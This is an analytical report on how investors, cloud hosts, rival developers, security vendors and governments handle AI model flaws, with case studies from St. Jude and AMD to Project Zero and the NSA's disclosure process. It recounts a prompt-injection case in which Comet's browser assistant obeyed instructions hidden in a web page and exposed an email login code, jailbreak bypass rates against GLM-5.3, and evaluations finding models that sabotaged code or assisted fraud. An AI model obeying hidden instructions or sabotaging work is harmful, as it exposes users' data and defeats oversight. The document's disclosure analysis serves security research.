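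Suppose a flaw costs Anthropic $10 billion in value and $4 billion of that moves to OpenAI. An investor with 15% of Anthropic and 5% of OpenAI loses $1.5 billion and gains $0.2 billion, so the second stake offsets the loss only slightly. But if both developers' models have the same flaw, the investor loses on both stakes, and has more reason to keep an industry-wide problem quiet than a problem with one developer. When Jassy told the Treasury secretary that every frontier model worried him, he was speaking against Amazon's financial interest in both companies, if people familiar with the call described it accurately.

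### Votes, board seats and the right to be heard

Amazon's shares in Anthropic are Class N, which carries no vote except where the law requires one, so they give Amazon no say in who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company that the seven co-founders control has 50.1% of the votes for the other seats.

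Amazon has a contractual right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues" and to raise concerns about them, according to *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The public version omits examples of these issues. The CMA was examining whether the partnership amounted to a merger. It did not decide whether these rights gave Amazon material influence, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply. In Google's case, which also involved consultation rights, the CMA found no material influence.

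Amazon had a formal way to press its concern about Fable 5 with Anthropic's management before going to anyone else, unless the two companies have since dropped that right. Nothing public shows whether Amazon used it.

These ties are easy to miss in a prospectus. The sections on principal shareholders and related parties are meant to show who might influence the company, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that they go by voting shares, so in Anthropic's prospectus they leave out the largest relationships. The cloud hosts' own filings also vary in whether they name Anthropic. Amazon's latest quarterly report does. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers only to "a private company", and Microsoft's 2026 filings don't name Anthropic.

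Anthropic is franker in the risk section of its prospectus, where it warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The warning is mostly about commercial harm, such as a host giving scarce chips to a rival it has also invested in, but the same combination of roles also affects what a host does with a flaw it finds.

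### What a host can do that other finders cannot

A cloud host can run far more tests on a model than most outsiders can afford, because it has a licence to the model, runs it on its own machines, and employs thousands of engineers who use it at work. Amazon told the CMA that its developers could build Anthropic's models into products across its businesses. A model developer that depends on a host for sales will also hesitate to cut it off, whereas it can close a security researcher's ordinary account once it notices the researcher's prompts.

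A host can also learn things that outsiders cannot learn by prompting a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the hosts could get data on usage and revenue, and that the companies shared information through regular meetings and staff exchanges. The hosts got some information through contracts that require the developer to share it, and some by monitoring customers on their own platforms. Usage data could show a host whether a jailbreak is spreading or which customers rely on the feature it abuses, while an outside researcher could only guess.

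The third advantage is the power to act. A host can remove a model from its platform without asking a government or publishing anything. Lichtenberg reports that customers who bought through the three hosts brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. No academic can respond to a flaw by cutting off part of the developer's sales. A host might do this to protect its customers until the flaw is fixed, but it would also push them towards the other models it sells. It would also lose its own fees, which is some evidence of sincerity if the flaw is serious.

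Finally, hosts sell computing to governments and know the officials who buy it, so they can get officials to listen when few other finders could, even if their evidence is no better. Jassy reached a cabinet secretary the same day he raised the Fable 5 findings with the White House. A university team with the same report would probably have waited in a queue at the agency that tests models.

The public contract terms lack the rules one would hope to find on what a host may test, who inside the company may see the results, and whom it must tell before it goes to a government. The FTC's summary of the main terms covers equity, consultation, exclusivity, spending, shared resources and new products, but not security testing. The CMA's description of the Amazon deal includes no such rules either. Anthropic published its financing agreements with Amazon and Google along with its prospectus, but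 Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. The redacted text could include a testing clause, but that can't reassure anyone outside the companies, because they can't read it.

### St. Jude Medical: a real flaw and a bet against the maker

Nobody has yet published a jailbreak after openly betting against the developer's shares, so the nearest evidence comes from two older cases in computer security. On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters Capital published a report on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, based on research by a small security company, MedSec. Muddy Waters disclosed that it had sold St. Jude's shares short, and MedSec's pay depended partly on how much that bet earned.

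MedSec gave St. Jude no notice. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have buried a private report. The Muddy Waters report described two attacks through the transmitter that patients keep at home to send data to their doctors. One made the implant malfunction and the other drained its battery. Muddy Waters left out the details needed to copy the attacks. It predicted that St. Jude could lose close to half its revenue for about two years. A cardiologist on MedSec's board advised patients to unplug the transmitters.

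St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day. The drop came after the health company Abbott had agreed to buy St. Jude for $25 billion. St. Jude called the report false and misleading and sued for defamation in September. Researchers at the University of Michigan produced the same error messages without any attack, by leaving a device improperly connected, which weakened the report's case. A security firm that the defendants hired for the lawsuit then reproduced the attacks and supported MedSec.

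In January 2017, days after Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that someone could alter the home transmitter and use it to drain an implant's battery or give a patient the wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude released a fix for the transmitter the same day. That August, the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The agency knew of no attack that had harmed a patient, and it advised people to keep using their transmitters.

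So MedSec had found a real flaw, and the company's flat denial was wrong. In an April 2017 warning letter, the FDA faulted St. Jude for how it had handled the findings of a 2014 outside security assessment, which gave Bone's argument more support. But the report was also exaggerated. Revenue did not fall as predicted, and unplugging the transmitter would have cut patients off from monitoring whose benefits the FDA thought outweighed the risk. The financial interest doesn't seem to have led MedSec to invent a flaw, but it probably affected how alarming the report was and when it came out.

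### AMD: true flaws, a day's notice and no crash

On 13 March 2018 an Israeli company, CTS Labs, announced 13 flaws in processors and chipsets made by AMD. It had given AMD less than 24 hours' notice, though researchers then commonly allowed 90 days. CTS Labs stated in a disclaimer that it might have "an economic interest in the performance of the securities" of the companies it wrote about. This was a much weaker declaration than Muddy Waters made, because readers could not tell whether CTS Labs had a bet on AMD's share price at all.

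Another firm, Viceroy Research, did bet against AMD. Within hours it argued in a long paper that the flaws made AMD's shares worthless and that the company would have to file for bankruptcy. Viceroy said it had received CTS Labs' work from an anonymous source.

AMD's shares barely moved. Investors may have noticed that an attacker needed administrator rights on a machine to use any of the flaws, and someone with those rights can already do a great deal of damage. Or they may have distrusted the sudden announcement and its disclaimer. The share price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

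The flaws were still real. CTS Labs had paid the security company Trail of Bits to check its work before publication, and Trail of Bits confirmed that the attacks worked as described but said most users faced no immediate risk. AMD confirmed the flaws a week after the announcement and promised to fix them through ordinary software updates. The short notice put users in less danger than it might have because CTS Labs had kept the technical details out of its public paper, but it left AMD unable to answer questions about its own products for a week.

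| | St. Jude Medical, 2016 | AMD, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the maker | None | Less than 24 hours |
| Interest declared | A short position, with the finder's pay tied to it | A possible interest, without details |
| Price on the day | Down about 5% | Little change |
| Were the flaws real? | Yes, the regulator confirmed them | Yes, the maker confirmed them |
| What was exaggerated? | The commercial damage and the danger to patients | The damage to AMD, above all by Viceroy |

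In both cases people first attacked the finders' motives, but the technical finding held up. Knowing the motives was more useful for judging the claims that went beyond the finding. Someone reading an investor's jailbreak report could reasonably check whether the prompt works and assess the forecast separately.

### How far a flaw moves a share price

Telang and Wattal's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), the standard study, covers 147 announcements of software flaws from 1999 to 2004. The researchers estimated how each company's shares would have moved that day without the news, given the rest of the market, and treated the difference as the effect of the announcement. On average, the vendor's shares lost about 0.6% on the day, equivalent to $0.86 billion in market value.

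Share prices fell further than average when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. A finder who wants the price to fall therefore has a reason to disclose a flaw before the developer can fix it, while a shareholder has a reason to insist on an embargo. Users also have a reason to want an embargo, though a shareholder might want it to continue well after users would be better off knowing about the flaw.

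An effect of 0.6% is too small to support much short selling. On a bet of $10 million it earns $60,000, before the costs of borrowing, research and lawyers. A 5% fall like St. Jude's earns $500,000. A short seller therefore needs a flaw that frightens the market more than a typical one would, or a way of describing a typical flaw that makes it frightening. For a big owner, the same 0.6% is a large sum. On Amazon's shares at the listing price it comes to nearly $1 billion, or about $1.7 billion including the unconverted notes.

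These estimates use an average from software companies of twenty years ago, which may not apply here. Telang and Wattal studied flaws that reached the press or a public alert service, so less publicized flaws probably had less effect. None of those vendors lost its main product for eighteen days because of a government order. A jailbreak's effect on Anthropic's value may depend more on how officials react than on the jailbreak itself.

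A newer study, Mitts and Talley's *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), suggests that some people trade before such news comes out. They compared companies that were about to announce a data breach with similar companies that weren't, and found unusual activity in options, contracts that can pay off when a share falls, in the weeks before the announcement. A breach is not the same as a flaw, and they couldn't tell who was trading. But an embargo on an AI flaw creates the same opportunity, because a small group of people know about the flaw for weeks before the public does.

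### What the law says about trading on one's own research

In the United States it is generally legal to discover a flaw through your own work, bet against the company, and then publish. American insider-trading law forbids deception, and trading on secret information without disclosing it is deceptive only when the trader owes somebody a duty. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was printing and bought their shares, because he owed no duty to the sellers.

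The Court closed part of that gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), which held that a person commits fraud by trading on information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. A later rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission adds that agreeing to keep information confidential is enough to create the duty. For AI flaws, then, a great deal depends on how the finder came to know:

- A researcher who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account has probably made no promise of secrecy, and can trade.
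- A bug bounty hunter who has signed a confidentiality agreement probably can't, and neither can a contractor or a member of a programme like Glasswing who learned of the flaw under its terms.
- A host is in between. Its own tests are its own research, but usage data and early access reach it under contract, and it would struggle to show that a finding owed nothing to them.

The law also limits how finders get information and what they publish. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009) that lying to get information can count as deception even when the liar owes no duty to anyone. That should worry a tester who invents an identity to enter a restricted programme. Publishing knowingly false claims about severity to move a price is fraud, whoever does it. Honest exaggeration is much harder to punish, and the St. Jude and AMD reports suggest that it is the more common problem.

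### A developer with a daily share price

Until November 2026 it was difficult to bet against Anthropic because its shares had no public market. Their value was largely a matter of judgment. At the end of September, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Amazon carried its preferred shares at the price of the last funding round, so a two-week scare might not have appeared in its accounts. Now a reported flaw can affect the share price within minutes, and anyone who can borrow the shares can profit if the price falls.

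Short sellers can now pay for jailbreak research, as Muddy Waters paid for research on pacemakers, so a researcher who thinks a developer's bounty is too low can take the work to them instead. Developers may have to raise their bounties in response, but they can't realistically match what short sellers could pay for the worst flaws. If a jailbreak were frightening enough to lower Anthropic's share price by 5%, a $100 million short position would earn $5 million, and few bounties come close to that.

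Once a developer is publicly listed, US rules also bar it from giving important information to selected shareholders who might trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic must therefore be careful when discussing an unfixed flaw with Amazon or Google, which need to know because they host its models but are also investors who could sell their shares. Companies usually handle this by temporarily barring people who have the information from trading.

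Public statements also carry more risk for a listed company. Anthropic's first statement on the June shutdown left out the exploit code, and as a private company it could correct the omission eighteen days later with few consequences. If a listed company did the same, shareholders who bought shares between the two statements could sue, arguing that the omission had misled them. The outcome would depend on whether the missing fact was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter. Even a minor jailbreak could meet that test if it had a small chance of causing another shutdown.

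## Rival developers and security vendors as finders

A competitor can profit from news of a flaw without owning or shorting any shares, because some of the developer's worried customers will switch to it. It also has reasons to keep quiet. Its own model may have the same flaw, and the developer it embarrasses can retaliate by testing the competitor's products or cutting off its access.

A rival that cared only about money would publish when

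g > (p × c) + (r × d)

Here g is the business it would win, p is the chance that its own product turns out to share the flaw, and c is the loss that would cause. r is the chance of retaliation, and d is the damage retaliation would do. If g is 40, c is 100, r is 0.5 and d is 20 (all invented values), publishing brings a net gain only if p is below 0.3.

But a rival can run the attack on its own model first instead of guessing at p. It can then stay silent if the attack works and publish if it fails. The public would then hear mostly about attacks that fail on the finder's own model.

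### Google's Project Zero

Software companies have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers have. Project Zero, a Google team set up in 2014, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Apple's and Microsoft's. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a fix. Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, or on day 90 if the company hasn't released one. The limit is 7 days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

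Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade before adopting a disclosure deadline. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The deadline was meant to speed vendors up, but it also limits Google's conflict of interest. Once the team has reported a flaw, a Google executive who wants to spare a partner or embarrass a competitor has little left to decide about its disclosure.

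Microsoft objected to how strictly Google applied its disclosure deadline. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled monthly update, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". His complaint about the timing was fair, since publishing two days early did nothing for Windows users. But if Google had made an exception for Microsoft, every other vendor could have asked for one, and Google would have been choosing among its competitors. Google instead introduced a 14-day grace period for any vendor with a fix already scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported.

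Between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 while they were still unfixed. Google counts 96.9% as fixed under deadline, but only 85% were fixed within the original 90 days. Judging by Google's totals, 83% met the deadline before the grace period existed, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the extra two weeks. Vendors' average time to fix a flaw did fall, from about 80 days to 52 over three years, according to figures Project Zero published in 2022.

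Google's own products get the same deadlines. Other Google teams normally can't see a report about outside software they depend on until everyone else can, which the team admits is "a little awkward at the office". The 2022 figures cover 346 flaws from 2019 to 2021, including 84 in Apple's products, 80 in Microsoft's and 56 in Google's. Those counts can't show whether the team looked equally hard at all three companies' products, and a deadline rule can't ensure that it does.

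Google's Project Zero has extended its disclosure deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws. Five were in Apple or Microsoft products, and one entry covers Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors in most of the world's computers. The other four were in Samsung modem chips that Google used in its own Pixel phones. Project Zero said it withheld those details because the flaws were unusually dangerous. That is plausible, and four cases are too few to show favouritism, but an auditor would still want to read those files first.

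Since July 2025, outsiders have been able to check more of this themselves. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google's Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, so anyone can count how many of its reports go to competitors. Google argued that these notices give attackers nothing useful, but that assumption was safer before AI models could find flaws from small hints. Willison, in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, relays a case from August 2026 in which automated probes reached a website within ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion. A patch still gives attackers far more to work with than a notice does, but the difference is shrinking.

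### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and described its tests in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, so the tests measured the models' trained behaviour rather than the full defences an attacker would face.

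| Tester | What it chose to test | Good news for the other company | Bad news for the other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming | Claude models protected hidden instructions as well as o3 or slightly better | Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, and refused up to 70% of questions in the tests of factual accuracy |
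| Anthropic | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage | o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including bioweapons |

Both companies published results favorable to a competitor, which is some evidence of good faith. The best evidence is how OpenAI handled one of its jailbreak tests. It took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and had an automated grader score the answers. Both Claude models scored worse than o3. A company that only wanted to look better could have published those scores without checking them, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, which affected Claude more often.

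The test designs still biased the results, and not always in the tester's favour. For one test, OpenAI reused conversations in which people had misled OpenAI's own models. Attacks tailored to one model tend to work less well on another, which gave Claude an advantage, as OpenAI acknowledged. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of the output. It also ran most tests in a text format that differed from the one OpenAI recommends, which may have hurt OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic disclosed both problems.

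OpenAI and Anthropic each knew the other was about to publish results on its models. That probably encouraged both to be fair, but it could equally have encouraged them to go easy on each other. They chose their own tests and could choose which results to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether either left out something embarrassing. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before publication and answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model.

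On 1 August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI engineers had used its coding tool in work on GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI said it used the access for benchmarking and safety. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the decision was unrelated to the joint evaluation, according to TechBriefly, and Anthropic told Wired that it would keep allowing access for safety tests. Even if these statements are true, a rival that tests a closed model through an ordinary account depends on permission that its developer can withdraw.

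Anthropic has continued to test other developers' models. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code or assisted fraud, among other things. The blog also lists Petri, a tool for automated behavioural tests that Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. A developer that doubts Anthropic's results can run Petri itself, which it could not do with a rival's private tests.

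### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of a rival's model, GLM-5.3, without a matching assessment of its own. The open-weight model comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. The assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), tested how well the model could attack software and how well its safeguards held.

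In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had announced in April. Older models never took full control. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

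Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results because it sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed developers stand to gain when open-weight models come under scrutiny. Critics such as David Sacks say such scrutiny could become regulatory capture. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already responded to the launch by publicly warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills.

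The finding also went against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells access to Mythos and was announcing that a free model comes close to matching it. That makes the claim more believable, though the case against open weights also depends on the two models being nearly equal.

Other testers support the claim about capability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks but put it about four months behind the leading US systems. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular has done testing for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't fully neutral. Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 look closer to the leading models than the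 other testers' figures do, largely because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was already four months old when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. That gap fits CAISI's estimate.

The safeguard figures are less informative than they seem. Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for safety testing, trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the screening and retrain the model to stop refusing. Even a bypass rate of 10% would not have stopped a determined attacker for long. The real disagreement between Anthropic and Z.ai is over whether to release the weights of such a model at all, which they can't resolve by comparing bypass rates.

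In June, defending Fable 5, Anthropic stressed that weaker models, including an open-weight Chinese one, could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. In September it warned that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers. The two positions are consistent, because Amazon's exploit was simple and the September tests were much harder. But both times Anthropic had picked the tests, and its judgement of severity suited its commercial interest.

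### Brave and Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages and act on the user's behalf. Brave makes a competing browser with its own assistant, Leo. In July 2025 Brave's researchers found that when a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a web page, it might obey instructions that a stranger had hidden there. In their demonstration, this exposed a login code from the user's email.

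| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity puts a first fix in place |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | The flaw appears to be fixed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes, and later adds that the fix is still incomplete |
| 1 October | Brave reports a related flaw, involving faint text in screenshots |
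| 21 October | Brave publishes the second flaw |

After the August report, Perplexity told reporters that it had worked with Brave and fixed the flaw. Brave waited 26 days before publishing the first time and 20 the second, far less than Project Zero's 90. A short deadline is easier to defend when the vendor can update its product within two days, as Perplexity did, but it also suited Brave, which was competing with Perplexity in a new market.

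Brave was still developing the same kind of feature for Leo and released a test version only in December, so it had no comparable product whose reputation the attack could hurt. To its credit, in October it described the problem as one that affects AI browsers in general, a warning that also applied to its own plans. It also reported a flaw in Fellou, a smaller competitor.

### Vendors that sell the protection

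A rival such as Brave gains if people abandon Comet, but a security vendor that sells protection for browsers needs people to keep using Comet and to worry about it. The vendor gains most from a flaw that looks like one example of a danger no developer can remove, because a complete fix would take away the reason to buy its product.

SquareX sells companies software to protect their employees' browsers. On 19 November 2025 it announced that Comet contained a poorly documented interface through which the browser's built-in extensions could run programs on the user's computer, which ordinary browsers block. SquareX demonstrated an attack in which a malicious extension posed as one of Comet's own and used the interface to launch ransomware.

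Perplexity called SquareX's report "entirely false" and an example of "fake security research". It said that a person would have to switch on developer mode and install the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asks for consent before it sets up local programs. SquareX said it had contacted Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity said it had received a link to a document it couldn't open, asked for access, and got no reply.

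Perplexity then disabled the interface in an update, which SquareX took as confirmation. The update confirms that the interface existed and that Perplexity could do without it, but not that the attack was likely, since a company may switch off a harmless feature to end bad publicity. SquareX argued that attackers could reach the interface in other ways, such as through a weakness in Perplexity's own website, but its demonstration did not use any of them. The denial "entirely false" was too strong, and so was any suggestion that ordinary Comet users routinely faced the demonstrated attack.

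Publicity prepared before a fix is out can also put other people's systems at risk, even when nobody disputes the flaw. In October 2026, word of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP leaked about two days before the planned fix, and the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Calif, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Willison quotes the PHP Foundation as saying that the video helped others develop working attacks sooner. Calif took the video down, but copies were already circulating.

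### The rules developers set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to look for flaws in other organisations' software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* set out how each company handles the flaws it finds.

| | Project Zero | OpenAI | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 |
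|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Others' products and Google's own | Third-party software | Open-source software, and closed software it has authorisation to test |
| Time before publication | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | No fixed time, usually with the vendor's consent | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or on release of a fix if sooner |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | May publish without consent | 7 days |
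| Vendor rates the flaw lower | May publish with its own assessment | May publish | Usually accepts the vendor's rating |
| Use of the finding inside the company | Google's other teams normally wait | OpenAI checks whether it uses the affected product and alerts its own teams | Not addressed |

Until January, Anthropic's reports fall under its older policy, with a 90-day deadline.

OpenAI's policy leaves it much more discretion than the other two. OpenAI may publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if it thinks the vendor is unlikely to act, or if disclosure is essential to protect OpenAI's own security or property. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether. OpenAI may use this discretion sensibly, but the policy could allow it to publish a competitor's flaw after three weeks and a partner's after six months. Anthropic also reserves exceptions, but its policy sets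 fixed targets, so an outsider can notice when it departs from them.

Neither policy mentions flaws in a rival's AI model. OpenAI's is written for faults such as memory corruption, and for reports that identify the affected versions of the code, whereas a jailbreak usually involves no faulty line of code. The policy could still be read broadly to cover a hosted model, which is third-party software in a sense. Anthropic's policy covers closed software only where Anthropic has authorisation, which would exclude an uninvited test of a model such as GPT-6.

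GLM-5.3 is a harder case, since Anthropic's policy does cover open-source software. If weak safeguards counted as a vulnerability, the 90-day deadline would have run until at least the end of October, but Anthropic published on 29 September. Waiting would have achieved little, because Z.ai can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Still, neither company has publicly committed to how long it will wait, or whom it will tell, when it finds a way past a competitor's safeguards. Both have made those commitments to maintainers of ordinary software, whom they mostly don't compete with.

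### What rivals add

Rivals have restricted models and private tests that neutral finders, such as universities, rarely have. Anthropic could compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model few outsiders were allowed to use, on a benchmark Anthropic had built for its own models. OpenAI could run tests on Claude that Anthropic's staff had not designed and might not have thought of.

Rivals also have a reason to keep checking. Brave retested Comet after each claimed fix and more than once found the fix incomplete, whereas a researcher who has collected a bounty has little reason to come back. A developer also cannot easily pay a competitor to keep quiet, or scare it with a lawsuit when the competitor has the lawyers to fight one.

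Rivals are least useful for finding flaws that their own models also have. A jailbreak that works on every leading model is among the most dangerous kinds, but each developer that finds one has a reason to fix its own model and say nothing. An outside group that runs the same attacks on several developers' models, as FAR.AI did, has no product to protect and is much more likely to publish the result.

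## Governments as finders, customers and regulators

Few governments sell AI models or own shares in a developer, so the motives that can sway a rival or an investor mostly don't apply to them, but they have others. An intelligence agency may want a flaw left unfixed so that the agency can exploit it. Officials in a dispute with a company may want grounds to act against it, and officials competing with another country may want evidence that that country's models are unsafe. Governments also buy AI models, so like other customers they have a reason to want flaws fixed.

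None of the three finders in the earlier example had anything to gain from silence, because none had a use for the jailbreak itself. An intelligence agency might have a use for it, and could then gain more from silence than from any form of disclosure. If it stayed silent, the people a repair would protect would never learn that the agency had chosen not to report the flaw.

### How US agencies decide whether to report a flaw

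The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It deals with zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

1. The agency that holds a flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
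2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. They have five days to say whether either choice would affect their work, offensive or defensive.
4. The submitting agency can bring in experts to argue its case. If the agencies still disagree, the review board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, and within one business day if criminals or a foreign adversary turn out to be using the flaw.

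The board includes the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, which use such flaws in their own operations, alongside the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Nobody from outside the government has a seat. The board also has intermediate options, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published the main criteria in 2014. According to Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, they include how widely critical infrastructure relies on the software, how much risk an unrepaired flaw creates, how badly agencies need the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, doubts that anyone can estimate the risk reliably. She used to work at Microsoft and says even Microsoft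 struggles to learn which medical devices and banking machines contain its code.

Agencies need not submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar understanding, though they must report it to the board's chair. Sellers typically ask for such an agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers some of the flaws that others are most likely to have already.

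The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. Daniel has said that for the first three years only the NSA reviewed its flaws, internally, so the agency with perhaps the strongest interest in secrecy was judging its own cases. A revised charter in 2017 put the National Security Council in charge and made disclosure the default. But the law requires only the reports to Congress, and a president can change the rest.

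The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the first official count of flaws the government disclosed. The total for fiscal year 2023 was 39, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had looked at in earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept. It also doesn't give the number that makers patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

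Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review, and a former NSA director put the figure at 91%. If that rate held in 2023, the 29 new disclosures would imply about 32 new cases, with 3 withheld. The board also released 10 flaws that year that it had previously withheld, and at 3 a year, those would have taken more than three years to accumulate. It may have been clearing a backlog from busier years, or it may withhold more than officials have suggested. Senator Ron Wyden, whose office published the appendix, also wants to know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

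### EternalBlue and the odds of keeping a secret

The best-known failure involves EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*, citing The Washington Post, reports that some NSA staff thought the tool so powerful that they argued for telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA told Microsoft only after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the tool.

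Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue, the tool stolen from the NSA, to infect more than 300,000 computers, disrupting hospitals and factories that had not installed the patch. The NSA's warning had helped Microsoft prepare the patch before the thieves published the tool. But the theft prompted that warning, and the NSA had already left American hospitals and factories exposed to the same flaw for years.

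A simple rule shows what such a decision depends on. An agency that gave full weight to the public's losses would keep a flaw for another year only if

u > q × h

Here u is the value of the intelligence the flaw yields in a year, h is the harm if somebody else learns of the flaw, and q is the chance of that happening within the year. If u is 10 and h is 100 (invented values), the agency should disclose the flaw once q exceeds 10%.

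Estimates of q, the chance that someone else rediscovers a flaw within a year, differ enough to reverse the answer. A Harvard study of more than 4,300 flaws found that other people rediscover 15% to 20% of them within a year. The RAND Corporation, using a smaller and different set, put the figure below 6%. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 56% at a yearly rate of 15% and 27% at 6%. NSA staff dismiss both studies because they say the agency knows whole classes of flaws that outside researchers don't. They may be right, but an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has an interest in believing this.

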